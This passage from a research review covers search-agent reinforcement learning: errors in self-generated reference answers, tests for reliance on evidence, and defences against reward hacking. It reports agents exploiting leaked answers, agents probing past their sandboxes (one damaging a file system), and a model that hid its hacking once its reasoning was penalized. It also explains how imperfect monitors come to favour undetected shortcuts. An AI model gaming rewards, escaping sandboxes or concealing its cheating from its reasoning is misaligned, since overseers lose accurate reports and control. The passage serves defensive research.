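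False agreement averaged 0.4% in the first round for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.3% for the 9-billion-parameter model. By the third round it had reached 6.1% and 8.8%. The agreement rate $A$, which is all the loop itself can observe, is related to the solver's true accuracy $T$ by

$$A=T-L+F$$

where $L$ is the share of correct answers that a wrong reference rejects and $F$ is false agreement. For the larger model in the third round, this gives 68.9 − 2.5 + 8.8 = 75.2%. A developer who saw only the agreement rate would overestimate the solver's accuracy by 6.3 points.

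The loop still improved the solvers somewhat. On a test of 1,325 questions from the usual seven sets, the smaller model's average score rose from 38.4% to 40.0% over the three rounds, and the larger model's from 40.9% to 42.8%.

### Repeated checking and CrossFit

One remedy is to check each answer before training on it. Chen and colleagues had the same model answer every question three times with the source document and three times without it. They kept a question only if each set of three produced a majority answer and the two majorities matched, and they used that shared answer as the reference. This voting removes occasional mistakes but not consistent ones. If the model gives the same wrong date for the bridge in 10% of attempts, that date wins a majority of three votes only 2.8% of the time, but at 80% of attempts it wins 90% of the time.

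Their main method, CrossFit, changes which solver scores the proposer. They split the source documents into two halves and train an extra solver on questions from each. Each extra solver then scores new questions from the half it wasn't trained on. In the bridge example, the solver that scores later questions about the page has never trained on the proposer's wrong date. The main solver still trains on all the questions, and the proposer's reward formula stays the same.

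| Model | Method | Proposer's answers correct | False agreement | Average test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Dr. Zero | 74.7% | 6.1% | 40.0% |
| | Repeated checking | 74.7% | 5.7% | 40.7% |
| | CrossFit | 81.9% | 3.0% | 48.8% |
| | Both | 84.3% | 2.0% | 49.1% |
| 9B | Dr. Zero | 73.7% | 8.8% | 42.8% |
| | Repeated checking | 77.0% | 7.2% | 43.6% |
| | CrossFit | 85.1% | 3.7% | 51.2% |
| | Both | 87.8% | 1.7% | 51.5% |

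CrossFit raised the average test score by 8.8 points for the smaller model and 8.4 for the larger. It also beat Search-R1, retrained from the same models, by 8.7 and 7.8 points. CrossFit used 72% to 79% more computation, while repeated checking used about 90% more for a gain of less than one point.

A further experiment supports the explanation that the scoring solver's training history caused the false agreement. Chen and colleagues replayed 3,000 saved questions and changed only what the scoring solver had trained on. Splitting the questions by document cut false agreement from 5.8% to 0.4% for the smaller model and from 7.3% to 0.1% for the larger. Splitting them at random reduced it only to 5.0% and 6.2%, because questions about the same document could land in both halves. A separate solver trained on the same documents didn't reduce it.

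The size of the improvement in test scores is harder to explain, because false agreement fell by three to five points while scores rose by more than eight. The effect of more accurate reference answers may have grown over successive rounds, but Chen and colleagues report no repeated runs of the full loop. The tests also used cover exact match, which can reward long answers.

Filtering questions can still help, despite the weak result for repeated checking. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, studied a similar loop for coding, in which the solver predicts a program's output and is rewarded only for agreeing with its own other attempts. When they admitted only programs that ran and produced the same output twice, accuracy rose from about 14% to 67%. Without this filter, the solver's attempts came to agree almost completely while its accuracy fell below 1%. Their filter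 ran each program, whereas repeated checking relies on the output of the same model that made the mistake, and search questions have no equally simple outside test.

### Errors that both remedies miss

Dr. Free assumes that the knowledge graph is correct. Its test measures how well the passages support an answer, not whether the answer is true or the question makes sense. One of its published examples reads "Which family of the payload specialist that flew on STS-41-D?" The reference answer is "Walker family", after Charles D. Walker, the payload specialist on that Space Shuttle flight.

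CrossFit relies on solvers trained on different documents making different mistakes, but all of them start from the same pretrained model. If a proposer mistakes the singer in the fragrance example for Beyoncé and gives "Houston" as her birthplace, both scoring solvers might also answer "Houston" from memory. Splitting the documents would not help, because the error would come from the pretrained model. The split would also not help if a page in one half had copied an error from a page in the other. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both limitations.

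Dr. Free's comparison with no passages gives some protection against errors learned in pretraining. If the anchor already gives Houston a high likelihood without the passages, adding them produces only a small gain. But the comparison would not catch a misreading that every copy of the model shares. If they all mistake the bridge's approval date for its opening date, adding the page raises the likelihood of 1908. A proposer that chose its own answers could then pass the likelihood test with 1908, and CrossFit's solvers would give the same answer.

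The *False Frontiers* audit would also miss errors in the source documents. GPT-6 Astra took its reference answers from those documents, so it would mark an answer that repeated a document's mistake as correct. The actual rates of false agreement after CrossFit could therefore be higher than 3.0% and 3.7%.

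## How can developers test whether an agent really relies on evidence?

Even when every reference answer is correct, an agent can get a high training score by using a shortcut instead of doing research. Testing it on held-out questions exposes the shortcut only if the shortcut fails on them, which is unlikely if they come from the same corpus as the training questions. In the opera example, the table would give away the answer to a held-out question about another opera just as easily. The agents that learned to use the Insider Lookup would also have answered new questions almost perfectly while the tool was available.

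A developer can learn more by changing one thing the agent may depend on and asking the same questions again.

| Change | Shortcut it can expose | Expected result for an honest searcher |
|---|---|---|
| Switch search off | Answering from memory | Few correct answers |
| Delete the key document | Guessing, or using a leak on another page | Longer search, then abstention |
| Add copies of a false claim | Accepting the first or most repeated answer | Continued search and the same answer |
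| Replace real names with invented ones | Answering from memory | About the same accuracy |
| Change the retriever | Queries that suit only the training retriever | A loss no larger than the new retriever explains |
| Move to another corpus or the live web | Leaks and habits specific to the training corpus | Similar accuracy, if the evidence is there |

### Switching search off

*DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) tested 11 systems on 200 HotpotQA questions without a search tool. GPT-5-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, answered 69% correctly at its highest reasoning effort. Search-R1 answered 32% correctly, and the original DR Tulu 19%. On 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, no system exceeded 2%. A good HotpotQA score with search on is therefore weak evidence that a system did research, unless the developer also reports its score with search off.

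This test shows what an agent can remember, but not whether it relied on memory when it had the search tool, since it may have looked up a fact it already knew. Developers can best use the result by setting aside the questions that the agent answers without searching, because a correct answer to one of them provides little evidence about its research.

Removing the search tool can also affect an agent's performance differently from removing the evidence. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) found that agents can do worse when they search without access to the supporting evidence than when they don't search at all. Their queries came mostly from their own hypotheses rather than from leads in the results. Even when a search returned supporting evidence, the agents often didn't mention it in their reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds.

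### Deleting the evidence

One way to test whether an agent relies on evidence is to delete only the page that should supply the answer. If the agent still answers correctly, it must be using its memory, a lucky guess or another page. In the opera example, deleting the home town's page would leave the table in place, so an agent that relies on the table would keep its score.

Developers can also delete every page that gives the answer and test whether the agent abstains. *EchoSpec* did this by querying the retriever with the question, the answer and the supporting passage, then hiding related pages that contained the answer. It repeated the process for up to four rounds, until no such page turned up. If pages with the answer still turned up after that, it discarded the question.

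Before reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model abstained on 47% of these questions. Within 100 steps of training with an exact-match reward, which gives no credit for abstaining, the rate fell to between 3% and 14% in three runs.

The fall is less serious than it sounds, because much of the original abstention had little to do with missing evidence. The models in this experiment abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was deleted than when it was intact. Developers should therefore report abstention rates for both conditions. These rates also depend on the prompt. Search-R1 abstained on 0.2% of the deleted-evidence questions with its usual instructions, but on 36.6% when the prompt allowed abstention. With that prompt, it also abstained on 30.2% of questions whose evidence was intact.

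*Bridge Evidence* (2026) describes a finer version of the test. The researchers deleted each document an agent had read, one at a time, replayed the rollout from that point and checked whether the answer got worse, the next query became less productive or the agent took extra turns. Over 23,322 observations from 1,000 HotpotQA questions, the measured effect of deleting a document had almost no correlation (−0.026) with a standard static score of its usefulness. Developers therefore cannot choose which page to delete by its apparent usefulness alone.

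### Adding copies of a false claim

In real corpora, many pages may copy one mistaken claim, while the primary source that settles the question appears once. *EchoSpec* tested how agents handle this, using 1,114 multi-hop questions and the 2018 Wikipedia corpus. A language model wrote short, unsupported passages stating a plausible wrong answer, and the researchers added one, three or eight paraphrased copies to the corpus, leaving the original source in place. For comparison, they also added the same passages with the correct answer substituted.

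One question is when the person William Flannery worked for as an architect entered the publishing business. The correct answer is 1887, but eight added passages gave the year as 1890. Search-R1 retrieved three of them with its first query and answered 1890 without looking up the employer, William Randolph Hearst.

Adding eight copies of a conflicting answer to the corpus overturned 58% to 73% of the answers that agents had previously gotten right. The result held for five base models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and seven agents trained by reinforcement learning. These percentages cover only the questions that an agent answered correctly on the unaltered corpus, about a quarter of the total for Search-R1. Some of those correct answers were probably lucky and would have changed in a second run anyway, but luck would not make an agent switch to the particular answer in the added passages.

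Training on exact match made the problem worse for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, raising the share of overturned answers from 59% to 68%. The true copies shortened Search-R1's rollouts as much as the false ones did, from 2.49 searches to about 1.9. This suggests the problem got worse because the agent stops searching as soon as a passage states an answer, true or false.

Most of the damage came from rollouts that never found the primary source. The table covers questions that each agent had answered correctly on the unaltered corpus.

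| Agent | Copies added | Found the source | Switched after finding it | Switched without finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 52.6% | 39.2% | 52.2% |
| | 8 | 20.1% | 30.8% | 69.7% |
| Trained on exact match | 1 | 72.0% | 27.0% | 56.8% |
| | 8 | 31.2% | 33.7% | 81.9% |

With eight copies, 84% of the trained agent's switches occurred in rollouts that had missed the source. Agents that found it rejected eight copies about as well as one. The search limits make the source easy to miss. An agent that runs four searches with three results each sees at most 12 passages, and if it keeps rephrasing the same question, every search may return the same three copies.

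However, failure to find the source explains only part of the problem. Rollouts that found it may have involved easier questions, which would make the agents look better at weighing evidence than they are. When the researchers forced Search-R1 to run at least three searches, it found the source more than twice as often, but eight copies still overturned 55.5% of its correct answers. Some of its extra searches only looked for confirmation, as in the guess-and-verify habit, except that the guess came from the corpus. Asked who wrote the song "The Story", it read the false answer, Tim Hanseroth, and then searched for his name instead of the song. He is a real songwriter who works with the song's performer, so the results seemed to confirm the claim.

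### EchoSpec's two-stage remedy

Reinforcement learning can't reinforce searching past the copies if the model almost never does it, so the first stage trains the model on examples. A larger model, with 32 billion parameters, attempts questions in altered corpora with a note listing the articles that lead to the source. The researchers keep a rollout only if it finds the source and answers correctly, or abstains after at least three searches when the source is gone. The larger model must also have seen each article's title in the question or an earlier result before searching for it, and must never mention the note. The smaller model then learns to imitate these rollouts without seeing the note.

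The second stage is reinforcement learning in corpora where the researchers have duplicated, deleted or edited the source, or added true or false copies of a claim. Because the true and false copies differ only in the answer, the agent cannot tell them apart reliably by their style. The reward is

$$R=\begin{cases}1 & \text{correct answer with the source found, or abstention when it is gone}\\ 0.25 & \text{correct answer without the source}\\ 0 & \text{abstention on an answerable question}\\ -0.1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

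If an agent has found the source and thinks its answer has probability $p$ of being correct, answering earns $p-0.1(1-p)$ on average. An unnecessary abstention earns zero, so answering is better if $p$ is above 9%. Without the source, the threshold rises to 29%. A separate bonus for finding the source and the articles leading to it doesn't affect this choice, because the agent receives it whether or not it answers.

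As in Rufus-Air, the trainer doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, because doing so would cancel the effect of the penalty's size in groups without a correct answer. When the researchers kept the division, the agent began to abstain on 61% to 79% of answerable questions within 50 steps.

The next table gives results for 7-billion-parameter agents. The columns for finding the source and answering correctly cover all questions.

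| Agent | Switched, one copy | Switched, eight copies | Found the source, eight copies | Correct, eight copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.9% | 58.8% | 7.1% | 5.5% |
| Search-R1 | 46.0% | 69.1% | 13.3% | 6.8% |
| Trained on exact match | 35.2% | 67.7% | 15.9% | 8.1% |
| Search-R1, at least three searches | 20.2% | 55.5% | 29.5% | 11.0% |
| EchoSpec | 14.3% | 28.9% | 25.8% | 16.7% |

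Both stages were necessary. With eight copies, the agent switched 47.2% of the time after the first stage alone and 69.4% after reinforcement learning alone. Accuracy remained low even with the full method, and part of the improvement depended on familiar wording. The agent switched 19.0% of the time when the same model wrote the training and test passages, and 38.8% when a different model wrote the test passages.

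The method improved abstention less. The EchoSpec agent abstained on 37.6% of questions without evidence and 27.8% with it, a gap of about 10 points. A version based on Llama 3.1 8B did much better, abstaining on 52.5% without evidence and 25.0% with it, a gap of 27.5 points. On the seven usual question sets, the Qwen agent answered 34.9% of all questions correctly, compared with 38.4% for Search-R1, but it was right on 47.1% of the questions it chose to answer.

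Another result complicates the claim that the EchoSpec agent relies on evidence. When the researchers edited the source to state a different answer, the agent gave the new answer to 14–17% of questions, compared with 15–19% for Search-R1. They say it sometimes abstains when the edited page conflicts with the model's memory. An agent that ignored its documents and answered from memory would also resist false copies, so developers need both tests to distinguish it from one that relies on evidence.

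### Replacing real names with invented ones

*ReSeek* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced FictionalHot, a set of questions about invented facts that an agent can't answer from memory. The researchers sampled 5,116 questions from six commonly used sets and had GPT-5 replace the real entities with fictional ones, so that Taylor Swift, for example, became Lila Starling. GPT-5 also wrote encyclopedia-style pages containing the new answers, and the researchers added these pages to the 2018 Wikipedia corpus. In a sample of 500, people found no Wikipedia entry for the invented names in 99.6% of cases and judged that the page supported the answer in 99.2%.

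The same paper introduces ReSeek, an agent that states after each search whether the results were useful. It earns a reward for that step if its judgment matches that of a separate relevance model, which compares the results with the reference answer. The table shows exact-match scores for methods using the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

| Method | TriviaQA | FictionalHot |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.408 | 0.001 |
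| One search | 0.585 | 0.012 |
| Search-R1 | 0.610 | 0.034 |
| ReSeek | 0.640 | 0.061 |

The score without search shows that memory no longer helps the agent. When the ReSeek agent searched Google instead of the altered corpus, it scored only 0.003 because the invented pages were not online. Its few correct answers were guesses on yes-or-no questions.

But the test is too hard to show much about how agents use evidence. Even ReSeek failed on 94% of the questions, although people had judged nearly all of the sampled ones answerable from their pages. Agents with 3 and 7 billion parameters score almost the same on FictionalHot, which Li and colleagues take as evidence that it isolates reasoning. A likelier explanation is that the retriever seldom returns the invented page, which would limit models of every size. A 30-billion-parameter model did much better than the smaller ones on several of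 the ordinary sets but reached only 0.071 on FictionalHot. Giving each agent the right page directly would show whether retrieval caused the low scores.

*MemoReason* (2026) describes a related weakness of tests with invented facts. If the real and fictional questions differ, the gap in scores may reflect difficulty rather than memory. Rewriting the pages can also move the evidence or change the reasoning needed. The safest design is to change only the names in each question and its pages, then compare the two versions question by question.

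### Controlling the quality of every document

In the main *DeepStress* experiment, Rousseau and colleagues replaced the retriever with a model that wrote one document for each query. Changing one quality at a time, they could make every document look untrustworthy, address an unrelated subject or contain severe factual errors. They tested 12 systems on 200 questions from each of HotpotQA and BrowseComp-Plus in seven conditions, for a total of 33,600 rollouts. The table compares Search-R1 with GPT-5-mini at low reasoning effort.

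| System | Documents | Correct | Abstained or ran out of searches | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | Good | 80.2% | 0.2% | 19.5% |
| | Untrustworthy in appearance | 79.0% | 0.0% | 21.0% |
| | Irrelevant | 14.5% | 6.2% | 79.2% |
| | False | 10.5% | 0.0% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | Good | 71.0% | 14.0% | 15.0% |
| | Untrustworthy in appearance | 62.0% | 22.5% | 15.5% |
| | Irrelevant | 31.2% | 44.0% | 24.8% |
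| | False | 29.0% | 45.0% | 26.0% |

Search-R1 almost always gave an answer, whatever documents it read. GPT-5-mini abstained more often when the documents were bad, though it still gave a wrong answer about a quarter of the time when they were irrelevant or false. Rousseau and colleagues attribute the brittleness of some agents to narrow rewards. That is plausible, but the systems also differ in size and much of their other training.

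The untrustworthy documents looked like clickbait but their facts were correct, so an agent was not wrong to use them on this test. Documents that look disreputable and contain false information would better test whether an agent considers its sources. The simulator also makes finding information too easy. To average 80.2%, Search-R1 must have answered at least 60% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly, although it answered almost no BrowseComp questions on the live web. The experiment therefore tests how agents use documents, but provides little evidence about whether they can find them.

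### Changing the retriever or the corpus

An agent may have learned queries that work only with its training retriever, so developers can test it with other retrievers. The EchoSpec agent, which was trained with E5, passed this test. With eight false copies, it switched answers 28.9% of the time using E5, 29.4% using another dense retriever and 25.1% using BM25.

A lower score with a new retriever doesn't prove that an agent has a narrow habit, because the new retriever may be worse. On the unaltered corpus, replacing E5 with BM25 lowered the EchoSpec agent's accuracy by 3.8 points and Search-R1's by 3.5. Since both agents lost about the same amount, BM25's weaker retrieval probably explains most of the loss.

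Moving an agent to the live web changes more than one thing. With Google, ReSeek's average score rose from 0.377 to 0.422 because fresher and better pages helped on the ordinary questions, even though its FictionalHot score collapsed. Leaked test answers could also raise a live-web score, so this test needs defences like those of *Glasseek*. Comparing the agent with one trained on the live web, as in the DR Tulu 2 experiment, helps explain a low score.

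### Reading the rollouts

These tests show that an answer depends on something, and reading rollouts can show what it depends on. One check is to compare when the correct answer first appears in the agent's own text and in a retrieved page. *FORT-Searcher* (2026) flags a rollout if the agent names the answer before any retrieved page contains it. This check is easy to automate, but it will miss an agent that guesses without writing the guess down.

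Developers can use a model to look for less obvious signs that an agent isn't relying on evidence. In *GrepSeek* (2026), a model reviewer rejects a rollout if the agent's reasoning or search command contains a specific fact that the agent could not yet know from earlier output or common knowledge. In one example, the agent searches for "6.213" when that number is the answer it is supposed to find. The reviewer also rejects a rollout if the agent says it needs no further search and then searches again. Search-R1's query for Tim Hanseroth would pass the first check because an earlier passage had named him. An auditor would also have to check whether the new search could have disproved the claim.

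An agent's comments about its sources can mislead an auditor. In the *DeepStress* experiment, when every document was irrelevant, a small agent called SpiqaDR said so in nearly all the sampled reasoning steps on HotpotQA. It still gave wrong answers to 52% of questions across the two question sets.

A correct citation also does not show that a model relied on the cited document. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model that answers "Berlin" and cites a document stating that Berlin is the capital of Germany. The model may have learned this from the document, or it may have known the answer and looked for a page that agreed. The answer and citation are correct either way. Developers can edit the document to name another city to help distinguish the two cases, because a model that relied on it should change its answer or report a conflict.

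Rewarding agents for correct answers doesn't seem to stop them from attaching citations after the fact. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) compared how often agents and their base models did this. On Natural Questions, Search-R1's rate was 1.2 points lower than its base model's, with a 95% interval from 6.9 points lower to 4.2 higher. ReSearch and a third agent showed no clear change either. The three agents' rewards didn't depend on whether a cited passage had produced the answer.

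Model reviewers are reliable for some judgments and poor for others. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), two model judges agreed with strict string matching on about 96% of 1,770 final answers. Judging conduct is harder. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of coding agents, measured agreement between a model and human annotators using Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

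where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It ranged from 0.85 for violations of file-reading rules to −0.02 for excessive use of resources.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* attributes the lowest kappa values largely to the rarity of those violations. Suppose two auditors read the same 100 rollouts and each flags two different ones. They agree on 96 rollouts, yet kappa is −0.02. The low value reflects a real problem here, because the auditors disagree about every suspected shortcut. A developer should therefore check how many of the flagged cases both auditors flagged, as well as their overall agreement.

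Careful human reading is more consistent but slow. For *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), two specialists checked every action and claim in 20 deep research rollouts, about 8,800 items. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.83, and each pass took 25 to 50 hours. Twenty rollouts are also too few to reliably include a rare shortcut. If 1% of rollouts contain a shortcut, a random sample of 20 has an 82% chance of including none of them, and a developer would need about 300 for a 95% chance of including at least one. It makes sense to have a program or model screen every rollout, then have people read the flagged ones and a random sample of the rest.

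### A small test plan

For a new agent, a developer could start with 400 questions whose supporting pages are known. The agent answers them twice on the unaltered corpus to show how many answers change by chance. It also answers them several times without search to show which ones it can answer from memory. The developer sets those questions aside and runs the remaining tests on the others. The table shows how to read the results.

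| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Many correct answers without search | Recall from memory |
| Correct answers after the key page is deleted, but not without search | A leak, or another legitimate source |
| Confident wrong answers after every supporting page is deleted | Guessing instead of abstaining |
| Fewer searches and a switch to the false answer when copies are added | Stopping at the first stated answer |
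| The old answer after the agent reads an edited source | An answer from memory or another page, with a citation added afterwards |
| A much larger loss than a comparison agent's with a new retriever | Queries that suit only the training retriever |
| A large loss in a new corpus that contains the evidence | A leak or habit specific to the training corpus |
| A large loss when another grader marks the same answers | Exploitation of the training grader |

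Deleting the key page is the best way to start looking for leaks, because the developer can then check which page supplied the answer in the rollouts that still succeed. If that page is a legitimate second source, the agent did not exploit a leak.

The tests with false copies and edited sources are most informative together. An agent that keeps its answer in both tests is probably using its memory, and one that changes its answer in both may believe whatever it reads most easily. An agent that relies on evidence should keep its answer despite the false copies and change it to match the edited source, or at least report that the source conflicts with other pages.

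With 400 questions, the plan can detect fairly large effects. Suppose a change turns 60 correct answers into wrong ones and 20 wrong answers into correct ones. Accuracy falls by 10 points, with a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. Detecting a fall of two or three points would require more questions or repeated runs.

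## What can be done during training to limit shortcuts, and what does it cost?

Testing a trained agent can reveal a shortcut only after training has reinforced it. To avoid reinforcing shortcuts, a developer can remove opportunities for them, look for remaining loopholes before training, teach the model beforehand to avoid shortcuts, or detect and penalize shortcuts during training. The most detailed reports are about coding agents, whose usual shortcut is to find an existing solution to the programming task. Each measure has a plausible counterpart for search agents, but their developers have published much less on how well these measures work.

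Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *MACO-RL* that, during an early training run in one coding environment, their agent exploited exposed reference solutions in 12.3% of all rollouts and in 42.8% of those that earned a reward. These figures imply that at most 19% of the rollouts that did not exploit a solution earned a reward. In response, the researchers removed the leaks they had identified and protected the test files.

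### Removing the opportunity

*One to More, More to One* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a layered protocol that a team at Alibaba used for software-engineering agents. The team first let agents work without restrictions, then read the rollouts. Some agents had looked for the fix in later versions of the project, and others on public hosting sites. The table lists the resulting controls and a possible counterpart in search for each.

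| Risk | Control for coding agents | Counterpart for search agents |
|---|---|---|
| The task description gives away the solution | Reject descriptions that contain code from the fix or name the files involved | Reject questions whose wording reveals the answer or an intermediate step |
| The starting materials contain the solution | Reset the project to its state before the fix and delete later versions | Delete answer keys and published rollouts from the corpus and the search index |
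| The agent tampers with grading | Apply only the agent's code changes to a fresh copy of the project, then add the hidden tests | Send only the answer and citations to the grader, which reads the cited pages from a clean copy of the corpus |
| The agent finds the solution elsewhere | Scan the whole rollout and give confirmed cases a score of zero | Scan queries and opened pages for answer keys and give confirmed cases a score of zero |

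Each of the first three controls blocks a different route, so a strong one does not make up for a weak one. The scan can catch some of what they miss, but it is harder to apply to search than to coding. A coding agent has little legitimate reason to download the finished version of the project it is repairing, but a search agent is supposed to look for pages that contain the answer. The scan therefore has to classify each page, as the corpus filters do.

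*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes similar problems on the platform where DeepSeek trains its agents. Agents searched logs and internal communication channels for leftover answers, and looked outside their sandboxes for existing solutions. DeepSeek now restricts which files and channels an agent can use and sets network permissions separately for each task. After DeepSeek introduced file and channel controls, an agent trying to get around them damaged a file system and forced it to shut down. The researchers write that no single mechanism can prevent all misbehaviour, and they don't measure how much these controls reduced it.

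Agents build some of DeepSeek's training environments. These agents use different accounts from the agents that train in the environments, and the platform deletes leftover files so that reference answers don't carry over into training. A search developer who uses a model to write questions needs the same separation, because an agent in training could use the model's notes, entity chains and supporting documents as an answer key if it could open them.

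### Looking for loopholes before training

Xiaomi's developers went further by using an agent to look for shortcuts in their environments. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how they prepared coding tasks for two models, the larger with about a trillion parameters. They removed build logs, leftover fixes and later project versions, and blocked network access to published solutions. They then gave the "hack agent" examples of shortcuts from earlier experiments and had it check for these and look for new ones.

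The hack agent found many routes that had not appeared in training and that the clean-up had missed. The developers closed them and ran the agent again, which exposed more. They repeated this until the agent could not find a successful exploit in any environment.

In search, the equivalent would be an agent told to answer the training questions without doing the research. It could paste whole questions into the search tool, look for copies of the question set and try to answer from a single page. With these tactics, it would soon find the table in the opera example.

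A developer can also test the grader. For office tasks, Xiaomi's developers created solutions that looked correct but did not do the work, and tested their rubrics on them. The developer of a search agent could give the grader blank answers, lists of candidate answers and reports with irrelevant citations before any agent can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes.

But a failed search for loopholes doesn't prove that none remain. A trick that works in one in 1,000 attempts has a 74% chance of never working in 300 attempts. Xiaomi's training used about 25,000 rollouts per step, so if the agent tried the trick at the same rate, it would succeed about 25 times per step. The agent also changes during training and may try things the hack agent did not.

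### Teaching the model beforehand

Xiaomi also trained the model on corrected examples before reinforcement learning. In cases where the model had reasoned its way towards a shortcut, the developers had it explain the mistake, revise that turn and continue with the task as specified. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that this improved the model's alignment, but gives no figures that separate its effect from that of the clean-up.

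Such teaching makes the shortcut rarer at the start of training without changing how much reward the shortcut earns. In the simple selection model described earlier, with a 95% success rate for the shortcut and 30% for research, cutting the shortcut's starting share from 1% to 0.1% means it reaches half of all rollouts in round 11 instead of round 7. Rad and colleagues' equation, in which rare habits grow much more slowly, predicts a delay from about round 40 to round 390. Teaching might therefore be enough for a short run if their equation is right, but would achieve little on its own if the simple model is more accurate.

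For a search agent, a suitable example might show the agent opening a page of test answers, recognizing what it is and continuing with independent sources. Such examples could also help after training, because the live web will still contain answer keys that the developer deleted from the corpus. They probably need to be this specific, because in the Insider Lookup experiment, mixing in general prompts about safety did almost nothing to stop agents from using the forbidden tool.

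### How many shortcuts must a detector catch?

If a shortcut remains available, the developer can change what it earns. Let $s$ be the shortcut's success rate, $h$ the success rate of honest research and $d$ the share of shortcut rollouts that the detector catches. A detected rollout loses any reward and pays a further penalty $c$. The shortcut stops earning more than research when

$$(1-d)\,s-d\,c\le h,\qquad\text{or}\qquad d\ge\frac{s-h}{s+c}$$

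If shortcuts succeed 95% of the time and honest research succeeds 30% of the time, cancelling the reward for detected shortcuts removes the incentive to take them only if the detector catches at least 68% of them. Adding a penalty of 1 for each detected shortcut lowers the required share to 33%. The table shows how these thresholds depend on the difficulty of the research.

| Success rate of research | Reward cancelled | Further penalty of 1 | Further penalty of 3 |
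|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 46% | 23% |
| 30% | 68% | 33% | 16% |
| 60% | 37% | 18% | 9% |

Training on hard questions requires a much better detector or a heavier penalty. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that including easier problems reduced shortcut-taking in coding, both with and without a detector. They also calculated that, under their own reward scheme and with a detector that was right 90% of the time, the average reward would be 0.8 for a shortcut and about 1.25 for an honest attempt.

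Xiaomi's developers cancelled the reward for shortcuts without adding a penalty. For most coding tasks, a grading agent compared all 16 rollouts, and if it confirmed that one had used a leaked or outside answer, that rollout's reward was set to zero before the trainer calculated the advantages. Xiaomi's advantage formula subtracts the group's mean reward from each rollout's reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Suppose four of the 16 rollouts pass the tests, two of them by a shortcut. Without the correction, the mean reward is 0.25 and all four get an advantage of 0.75. With it, the mean falls to 0.125, so the two legitimate successes get 0.875 and the two shortcuts get −0.125, the same as an ordinary failure.

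Removing the two shortcut rollouts from the group would have a weaker effect. The honest successes would get 0.857, but nothing in the update would discourage the shortcut.

### Why an imperfect detector favours what it misses

The thresholds above assume that the detector is equally likely to catch any shortcut. In practice, it may catch one kind nearly every time and regularly miss another. Suppose it catches 90% of rollouts that use an obvious shortcut, such as opening a known answer key, but only 10% of those that copy the answer from an unlisted forum page. Both shortcuts succeed 95% of the time, research succeeds 30% of the time, and the further penalty is 1. The average rewards are then

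$$\text{obvious: }0.1(0.95)-0.9=-0.81,\qquad \text{hidden: }0.9(0.95)-0.1=0.76,\qquad \text{research: }0.30$$

If 95% of the shortcuts are obvious at first, the detector catches 86% of all shortcuts, far above the 33% threshold. But a hidden shortcut still gets a higher reward than research. The simple selection model gives the following result when 5% of rollouts use either kind of shortcut at the start.

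| Round | Rollouts with the obvious shortcut | Rollouts with the hidden shortcut | Rollouts the detector flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8% | 0.3% | 4.3% |
| 5 | under 0.1% | 2.5% | 0.3% |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 19.9% | 2.0% |
| 15 | under 0.1% | 70.8% | 7.1% |

At round 5, the penalty appears to have worked. By round 10, shortcut-taking has quadrupled, but the detector still flags less than half as many rollouts as at the start. The detector was accurate before training but is now inaccurate because training changed the mix of shortcuts.

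The coding experiments by Wong and colleagues show the same problem. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model ten times with each detector. With two realistic detectors, a model judge and a probe that classifies the model's internal activity, most runs still ended in widespread cheating. Simulated detectors made random errors, which gave the model no reliable way to avoid detection. They suppressed cheating at least as well as the realistic detectors, even when they were less accurate before training.

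*MiMo-V2.6* reports that the share of rollouts with confirmed reward hacking stayed below 2% throughout training, but this figure excludes any shortcuts the grader missed. Better evidence that the training worked is that the larger model's score on a separate set of long programming tasks rose from 58.4 to 72.6. That gain would be hard to explain if the model had mostly learned undetected shortcuts, unless they also worked on the test. Xiaomi's developers also audited rollouts offline throughout the run and used what they found to repair the environments.

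### Google's accidental test

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, disclosed in October that Google had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning in one training run. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model.

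During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer who searched the reasoning for hacking terms would have wrongly concluded that the model was cheating much less.

A rough calculation shows how misleading the model's reasoning had become. If hacks rose by 26%, as the features associated with hacking did, there would be 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model did not mention would rise from 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would fall from 89 to 80. The 61% drop in hacking terms therefore greatly overstates even the fall in openly discussed hacks, which would be about 10%.

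In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the fall in mentions. The comparison is less informative about whether the penalty also caused the rise in hacking, since reinforcement learning can increase hacking by itself.

Even when the penalty leaves out the reasoning, the reasoning may still misrepresent what the model is doing. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* found that when training included the usual penalty for drifting from a reference model, some models learned to hack while their reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem.

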